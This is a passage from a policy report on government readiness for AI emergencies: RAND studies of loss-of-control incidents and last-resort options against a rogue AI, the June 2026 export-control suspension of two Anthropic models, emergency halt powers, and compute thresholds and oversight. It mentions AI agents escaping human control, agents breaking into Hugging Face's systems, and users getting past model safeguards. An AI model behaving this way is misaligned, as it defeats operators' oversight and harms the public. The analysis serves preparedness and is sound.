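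The harm may be even more concentrated than the break-ins. A hospital that loses its records for a week can suffer far more harm than a shop that loses its website, and an intruder in a small supplier may be able to reach its larger customers. Reviewers should therefore ask how long it took for 95 per cent of organisations to finish repairs, what share never finished, and what the separate figures are for hospitals, schools, water utilities and local governments. If a million servers used cPanel, the 98 per cent repair rate it reports would still leave 20,000 exposed.

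The tail matters most when attacks continue for months, as they can once anyone can download a capable model.

### Emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system

Installing a fix does little against an AI system that is acting outside its operators' control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, divides preparation for such an event into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Developers and governments lack a shared definition of loss of control, which makes it hard to say when an emergency has begun. The study recommends agreeing on warning signs, deciding who must be told, and preparing containment measures before an emergency.

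RAND also ran a tabletop exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played senior US national-security officials during a cyberattack of uncertain origin, in a scenario where AI agents had escaped human control. Their choices depended heavily on whom they held responsible, so uncertainty about the source made it hard to settle on a response. RAND concluded that the government needs faster technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and response options prepared in advance. This kind of exercise can't show whether technicians could carry out the officials' decisions, for example by finding and disconnecting every machine running the agents.

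The options are poor if containment fails. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), another RAND paper, examined three last resorts against an AI system that has spread around the world: disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the system. None looked reliable, and the explosion or the shutdown would do enormous damage. An assessor should therefore give little credit to any plan that begins after an AI system has copied itself widely.

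### Telling a tested plan from a written one

In their opinion article *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue that leaders can't know how prepared their teams are without realistic exercises. Their own exercises revealed that the documented procedure left out some of the people, inside and outside the organisation, whom staff would need to contact. Nobody would have noticed the omission just by reading the procedure.

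For each promise in a plan, a reviewer can ask for a record that only a test or a real event could have produced.

| Promise in the plan | Evidence of a test |
|---|---|
| Staff can suspend a misused account within an hour | Timed records from an unannounced drill, including one at night or on a weekend |
| The developer can withdraw a hosted model | A trial withdrawal from part of the service, with a list of the customers it affected |
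| The operator can find every affected system | Its list from the PHP emergency, compared with an independent scan |
| Backups will restore the service | A full restoration on clean machines, with the time it took |
| Partners will help | The partners' own records of a joint exercise |

The record should include failures. A realistic exercise usually finds something wrong, so a report that lists no problems may mean the test was too easy. The reviewer should check that somebody corrected each fault and repeated the test. West and Gologorsky recommend measuring the same skills in comparable exercises over time. In their example, an analyst improves from 50 per cent accuracy in four hours to 75 per cent in three. They also recommend testing how a team communicates and makes decisions under pressure, since good analysts can still respond badly as a group.

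Even a perfect record proves less than it may seem to. If a response works with probability *q* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *qⁿ*. The lowest value of *q* that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is:

q = 0.05^(1/n)

*q* could be as low as 5 per cent after 1 successful test, 55 per cent after 5 and 74 per cent after 10, if none fail. An organisation would need 29 successes without a failure to show that its response works at least 90 per cent of the time. Most organisations can't stage that many full exercises, but they can test individual steps, such as suspending an account or restoring one server, far more often. Those tests don't show that the steps will work together, and a real attacker will try to disrupt the steps, so the estimate for a real emergency should be lower still.

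## Giving officials the authority and staff to act quickly

OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026 without anyone ordering it to. But if a developer doesn't believe its model is dangerous, an official may have to order a halt, which requires legal authority and enough expertise to judge the evidence. The time needed to authorise a halt is the authorisation term in the response-time formula. It can be a few hours or several years, depending mostly on whether the official already has the legal authority.

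### Three legal speeds

Passing a new law is usually the slowest way to give officials authority. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Developers had to follow those rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

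Other parts of the Act will take even longer. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The postponement took eight months to pass and became law only days before the deadline, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The first of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and others from 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

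Some legislatures act faster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a less strict one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

An agency can also issue a rule under an existing law. In January 2025 the Biden administration used a 2018 export-control statute to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of some models' trained parameters. Companies had until May to comply with most of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that same month. The administration promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. An agency can issue a rule within months and withdraw it as quickly, though US agencies usually have to publish a draft and invite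 comments before issuing a rule, which takes longer.

Officials can act fastest when they have emergency powers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and two of the world's most capable AI models went offline that evening.

The AI Act is a good example of the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than the law can follow. Legislators also tend to act after the damage is done. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, after unemployment had peaked at 10 per cent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

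The June letter fits the idea less well, because officials acted within hours once they found a law they could use. But Congress had written that law to control exports, so it contained no test for when an AI model is too dangerous to stay online. When legislation is slow, officials may therefore be able to act quickly but lack suitable standards for deciding when to do so.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

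On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed licensing through the order, because it relied on no statute that would allow him to do so.

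Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reportedly got around some of its safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that another official described the export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

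The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It also says that the company reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

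Officials allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls in full. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users began to regain access on 1 July.

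The episode also affected other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework was now voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

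The episode is good evidence that the US government can take a hosted model offline within hours. But the conditions were favourable, because one company ran both models on machines it could control and obeyed at once despite disagreeing. The few hours also exclude the time it took to find the weakness and hold the talks that preceded the letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

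### Objections to the order

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible, but says officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, partly because one of the provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

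A more fundamental problem is whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the parameters or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

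The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might eventually reveal the technology, because a foreign developer could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter targeted the models and did not identify any such answers. The government's case looks strongest for the trained parameters and weakest for ordinary use. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and a court might stop officials from using the same power again.

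Critics also object to the secrecy. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not release it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. Without seeing the rules, developers can't prepare for them and outsiders can't check whether officials apply them equally.

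Unequal treatment was a serious concern because the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of hostility, and the Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified emergency measure or a punishment.

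The best defence of the order is that officials may have to act before the facts are settled. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the argument that a government that fears a dangerous release should stop access first and examine the technical merits later. This makes sense if the harm could be fast and hard to reverse. The argument is weaker if competitors' models offer the same capability, as Anthropic and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders maintained, because attackers could switch to one of those.

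### Who can order a halt

| Place | Who could order it | On what evidence | How fast | What review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in force | The Commerce Department, through export controls | No published standard for AI models | Hours, in June 2026 | The company can seek a licence or sue, though the statute limits court review |
| United States, **proposed** SAFE AI Act | The federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
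| California, in force | Nobody under SB 53, though the attorney general can seek civil penalties | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| California, **proposed** | The state | An "emergency", not yet defined | Immediately | Not yet defined |
| European Union, in force | The European Commission | That a halt is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed time | EU courts |
| United Kingdom, in force | Ministers, through general emergency regulations | A serious threat to human welfare, the environment or security, and an urgent need to act | Possibly hours | Parliament must approve within 7 days, and the regulations lapse after 30 |
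| China, in force | The internet regulator and other agencies | A serious breach of the rules, or a refusal to correct one | No fixed time | Administrative appeal or the courts, at least formally |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists California's proposals, which come from a report that Newsom's government released on 18 November 2026. Besides the shutdown power, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their own models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the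 next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on legislation from January. Until a law passes, an assessor should not count these powers towards California's capacity to respond.

The EU has a clearer legal basis for acting than the United States but would probably act more slowly. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows the Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. The Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice", but it could skip the formal dialogue, which is optional, in an emergency. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

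Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can order safety measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawing a model doesn't repeat this condition, although withdrawal is the more drastic step. EU courts would expect the Commission to show that a withdrawal was proportionate, so in practice it would probably want an evaluation anyway, which would take time.

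Britain has no law specifically for halting an AI model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad temporary powers in an emergency, and they could probably use these to shut down machines in Britain. But many of the models that British people use run on machines in the United States, where these powers do not apply. To halt one of those models, ministers' best option might be to ask the developer or the US government for help.

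China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, not models a developer is still testing internally. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market has a similar limit. Most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents happened during internal tests, before officials could have used a power that begins at release.

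Officials would have to act on an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. But Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

### Staff who can judge the evidence

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, AI systems that speed up AI research escape human control. In the second, a foreign attacker steals a powerful model's parameters. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they considered how officials would detect and respond to the threat, and where those efforts would fail.

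In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees at the company are worried, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors working inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They also called for an emergency unit, plans for specific scenarios, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility among agencies. At the time, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI.

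Two years later, critics still saw many of the same gaps. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said of the June orders that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based". In October, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. These are opinions, and Khan served under the previous president, so an assessor should ask the agencies themselves how many people could evaluate a dangerous model right away.

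Senior officials in Washington can act fast, as the Super Intelligence Force showed in October with its same-day demand for disclosure. But deciding whether a newly found weakness makes a model too dangerous to stay online takes much more technical skill than demanding information. After that month's disclosures, a director at the legal research group LawAI called for the power to investigate serious incidents and for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next incident.

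The agency with authority over AI developers is often not the one with technical expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff who test leading models, but it cannot order a developer to stop. The US Commerce Department could order a halt without showing publicly that it had tested the claim behind the order. Anthropic says the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before its release. Amazon still found the weakness that worried officials, so a government needs ways to receive and check outsiders' findings, as well as testers of its own.

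Officials may need to respond at night or over a weekend. The June letter, for example, arrived late on a Friday afternoon. Keeping one desk staffed at all times takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person works about 35 of them after leave and training. A unit with two specialists always on duty for each of cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control would need about 30 people. A smaller unit could have staff on call at night, but it should test how quickly they answer.

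Governments can also use outside expertise. Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. These auditors could reduce the number of specialists the state needs to hire, but developers may pay them or control what they see, so officials still need enough staff to check their work. The Commission said that it had built the structures and skills it needed before its enforcement powers began, but a joint exercise with a developer would be better evidence of its readiness.

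### Limiting error and abuse

The case for broad emergency powers is that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. Under a narrow law, a harm may double while officials look for a clause that covers it. Officials might also have to act on weak evidence, because the harm could become irreversible before they have proof.

However, officials who act on weak evidence will order many mistaken halts. Suppose they receive 100 alarming reports, of which 2 are real emergencies, and order a halt in 90 per cent of the real emergencies and 10 per cent of the false alarms. They would order about 12 halts, about 10 of them mistaken. Each mistaken halt could cut off hospitals, businesses and the security teams that use the model to repair flaws.

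Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly somebody can correct the mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an emergency is real, *H* the net harm that a halt prevents if it is real, *C* the daily cost of a mistaken halt, and *d* the number of days until a review ends it. A halt is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C × d

Suppose a halt would prevent $1 billion of harm in a real emergency, and a mistaken halt costs $10 million a day until a review ends it. If the review takes 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, officials should be at least 15 per cent sure that the emergency is real before ordering a halt. If it takes 3 days, 3 per cent is enough. About 15.5 per cent of the halts in the example above are justified, so they are barely worthwhile with an 18-day review but clearly worthwhile with a 3-day one. A government that wants to act on weak evidence should therefore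 pay for reviewers who work quickly.

Fast review does less to prevent deliberate abuse. Officials could halt the model of a company that criticises them and leave an equally capable competitor's alone, or threaten a halt to get something from a company. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. To limit such abuse, it wants Congress to make any power to restrict a model temporary, require officials to disclose when they use it, and allow courts to review it and Congress to override it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism.

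Setting triggers before an emergency could help with both error and abuse. A trigger is a condition that allows officials to act once it is met. Wasil and colleagues recommended them in 2024. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the summaries of the Californian and federal proposals do not specify what evidence would count as an emergency or a "serious and immediate danger". Whoever holds the power would have to decide that under pressure.

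For a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards, a law might allow a 72-hour suspension if:

- two independent teams have reproduced the method
- it gives users a listed dangerous capability that other available models do not
- the developer can't block it within a day

A judge would have to approve any extension. On Anthropic's account of the June episode, the second condition would not have been met, because other models could find the same flaws. On Sacks's account, the method made a cyber weapon usable, and all the conditions might have been met. Officials would have had to find out which account was right, and could have published the answer. It would also have been harder for them to single out one company, because the same conditions would apply to every developer.

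If several public models have the same dangerous capability, none of them would meet the second condition. In that case, the law should allow officials to restrict all of them together.

Written triggers won't cover every danger, and a developer might learn to stay just outside them. A government could keep a broader power for unforeseen emergencies but limit each use to a day or two, with a judge reviewing the evidence almost immediately. The triggers should require less proof when the harm may be irreversible, as with the possible release of a new biological agent, because officials can lift a halt that turns out to be mistaken.

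## Using oversight of computing power to find and stop dangerous activity

Officials who want to stop an AI system need to know where it runs and who controls the machines. Overseeing compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, can help with both. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which are much easier to count than copies of software. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing performance. A government that knows where those data centres are can ask who is using them and, if it has the legal power, order the owner to stop a job or cut the electricity.

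Records of chips and rented machines show how much computing a customer does, but not what it is for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, even the best possible register of data centres would have shown only a well-known AI company doing a lot of computing.

### What each instrument can do

| Instrument | What it reveals | What it can stop | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
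|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | Which developers train very large models, and how they say they manage the risks | Nothing directly, but crossing one brings legal duties | EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks | In force in the EU (10²⁵ operations) and California (10²⁶); New York (10²⁶) follows in January 2027 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute | A provider can refuse a customer or cut one off | Possibly within hours, once the provider has a reason to act | Mostly a proposal |
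| US chip export licences | Who wants advanced chips, and where | Sales, and some remote use of chips abroad | Before delivery | In force, and extended in November 2026 |
| Chip location checks | Whether an exported chip is where it should be | Nothing directly, but officials can investigate the owner or seller | At the next signal or inspection | A bill in Congress |

A training threshold is the number of individual calculations, called operations, above which a developer has extra duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Officials mostly have to trust the developer's own count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical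 way to check it.

Cloud providers could check customers' identities somewhat as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for providers to make these checks, keep records and enforce rules. Such oversight is easiest for training, because a few large customers book many machines for a long time. Requests to a finished model are far more numerous, and software sends many of them automatically. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found that 15 could draw on technology already in commercial use. However, they depend on a cooperative provider, and none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

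The US government extended its chip controls on 19 November 2026, four days after announcing the change. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced US-controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. To comply, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its large customers, so the rule works as a limited customer check.

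The Chip Security Act would add location checks. The government could choose among inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of the chip designer Nvidia told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing.

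Even if the bill passes, the checks may come slowly, because the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives officials up to a year to require them. Rehman, who has no legal training, also makes what seems a fair objection that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections when they should be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are. In early December the Senate had still not passed the chip-export legislation attached to the annual defence bill, according to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026).

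Of these instruments, only a cloud provider's power to cut off a customer would do much during a fast-moving attack. The others mainly help officials decide whom to watch, or keep compute away from certain buyers. An assessor should therefore count the instruments mostly as prevention and early warning, and should subtract days from the response time only if officials have shown that they can trace a suspicious job to its owner and get it stopped.

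### Testing the thresholds against the 2026 Claude models

A training threshold is useful only if the most capable models exceed it, and they may not. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out.

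California's threshold can therefore miss a leading model, but it may still cover Anthropic. A developer has duties under SB 53 if even one of its models is above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. However, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer would have no duties under SB 53.

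The EU's threshold is ten times lower and so catches more models. Anthropic hasn't published a training compute figure for each Claude model, so outsiders can't tell how many the EU threshold covers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in American law to bring more of them under regulation, which implies that some fall between the two levels. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended the lower figure since June. McCandlish says the change would affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

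McCandlish also blames the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This is hard to confirm because the models were OpenAI's, and he acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. Even if the models had used far more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded the break-in. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more developers but wouldn't require them to report more kinds of incident.

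### How quickly a capability falls below a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to the number of training operations, *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

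Here *k* measures how much extra compute raises the score, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. Better methods raised *b* by about 0.297 a year among leading models. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used a single training recipe. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

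The table applies this rate to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now. For illustration, the last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that training takes 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 150 |

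The computing power needed to train a model with this capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months. Officials would also have far more sites to watch, because many more organisations can afford 900 chips than 32,000.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year, and they depend on the assumption that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The capability would fall below the EU threshold in about 25 months at threefold a year, and in about 7 months at fiftyfold. An assessor who relies on a threshold should ask how often officials revise it, because even at threefold a year it would be out of date within a few years.

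Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. If progress is sixfold a year, a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would make up for 15 months of it, and a cut to 10²² for about five years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify thresholds and would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest of the four would also regulate training from 10²² upwards.

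*Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful uses of small models with that needed for ordinary work, such as detecting spam, transcribing customers' calls and predicting protein structures. It concluded that compute thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would significantly disrupt the ordinary ones.

### Tracking the frontier and restricting a fixed capability

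In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why compute oversight suits some aims better than others. She distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government with a frontier target wants to track or limit the most advanced systems, whatever they can do at the time. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from dangerous people.

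Building the most advanced system usually takes a huge number of chips, and that number tends to grow, but reproducing any particular ability takes less computing power over time. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years. She compares this to an imaginary world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more intrusive and less effective.

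Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips. Helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons requires a fixed level of capability, so compute oversight can at most delay the spread of that capability and give defenders time to prepare. Toner does not extend her argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

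A model is harder to stop once it has been trained. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials may be able to interrupt training by acting at just one or a few large sites. If many people have copies of the trained model, officials would have to find every small cluster that could run one, and a government would struggle to prove to others that it had deleted all its own copies.

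Kaplan's figures weaken the case for thresholds even as a way to track the frontier, because the size of one training run no longer reliably identifies the leading developers. But Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it to run experiments and generate training data. The total compute a company controls may therefore be a better sign that it is at the frontier than its largest training run. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* already include thresholds based on computing capacity, which would apply to clusters that can perform more than 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second (very roughly 100 or 1,000 advanced chips).

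How much the new figures matter depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. backslashN called the figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than planners expected. Nesov was less worried. He guessed that a model as capable as the first Fable might need about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods, and that a stronger model might need more. If he is right, large sites are still the main place to look for now. Neither had access to the training figures for individual models.

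OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure has a similar weakness. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone might therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Kaplan wants to combine several measures and have independent evaluators test models inside the company. Compute remains useful as a first filter for deciding which companies to examine, as long as officials judge the danger by testing what the models can do.

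### Where the data centres are

AI data centres are very unevenly distributed. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the systems they catalogued by March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are approximate because the catalogue covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that University of Oxford researchers had counted just 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. The absolute numbers have certainly changed since then.

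A government's options depend on both where the machines are and who owns them.

| The country has | What its government can order, if its law allows | What it cannot order |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres owned by its own companies | Inspections, records and a shutdown, as well as changes to what the company does abroad | A halt to copies that foreigners run elsewhere |
| Only foreign-owned data centres | Inspections of the building, records held locally and a shutdown of the site | A halt to the same model in the owner's other data centres |
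| No AI data centres | Limits on selling or using the service within the country, including by its own agencies | An inspection or shutdown of the machines |

A shutdown order against a foreign-owned data centre may be quick but imprecise. If the local staff don't know which machines run which model, the government could stop the dangerous activity only by cutting off every customer. Even then, the model might keep serving the same users from another country.

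The country that controls the supply of chips may have more say over a data centre than the country that hosts it. Under the November rule, exporters need a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying users with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore need American permission to equip a data centre in Malaysia when a qualifying American company would not. If this leads to more American-owned sites, Malaysia will host more machines without gaining much control over the companies that run them.

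A country without data centres can still regulate what companies sell there. The EU applies its 10²⁵ threshold to models offered in the EU even if developers trained them elsewhere, and few developers would want to lose such a large market. A small country has much less leverage and, like Britain, may have to ask for voluntary help.

When a country needs a foreign government to act, an assessor should add the wait to the country's own response time. If harm doubles every 2 days, a 5-day wait makes the total harm almost six times as large. A country that depends on such help should agree in advance whom to call and what evidence that government will need, then run a joint exercise to time its response.

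## Detecting and controlling outbreaks that AI may make more likely

A government that can't shut down a foreign data centre can still limit the damage if somebody uses an AI system hosted there to help start an outbreak. Health services need much the same staff, tests and supplies whether a pathogen came from an animal or a laboratory, so natural outbreaks are the best available evidence of how well a country would cope with one that AI made possible.

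### The cost of finding an outbreak late

If an outbreak starts with one case and the number of cases doubles every 4 days, there are 3 or 4 cases on day 7 and 128 on day 28, about 38 times as many.

Late detection also makes the rest of the response harder. Contact tracers look for people whom a patient may have infected and check on them until they are no longer at risk of falling ill. Uganda identified 831 contacts for 20 cases of Ebola disease in 2026, or about 42 per case. At that rate, officials would have about 140 contacts to follow on day 7 and about 5,300 on day 28. If each tracer can visit 20 people a day, officials would need 7 tracers on day 7 and 266 on day 28.

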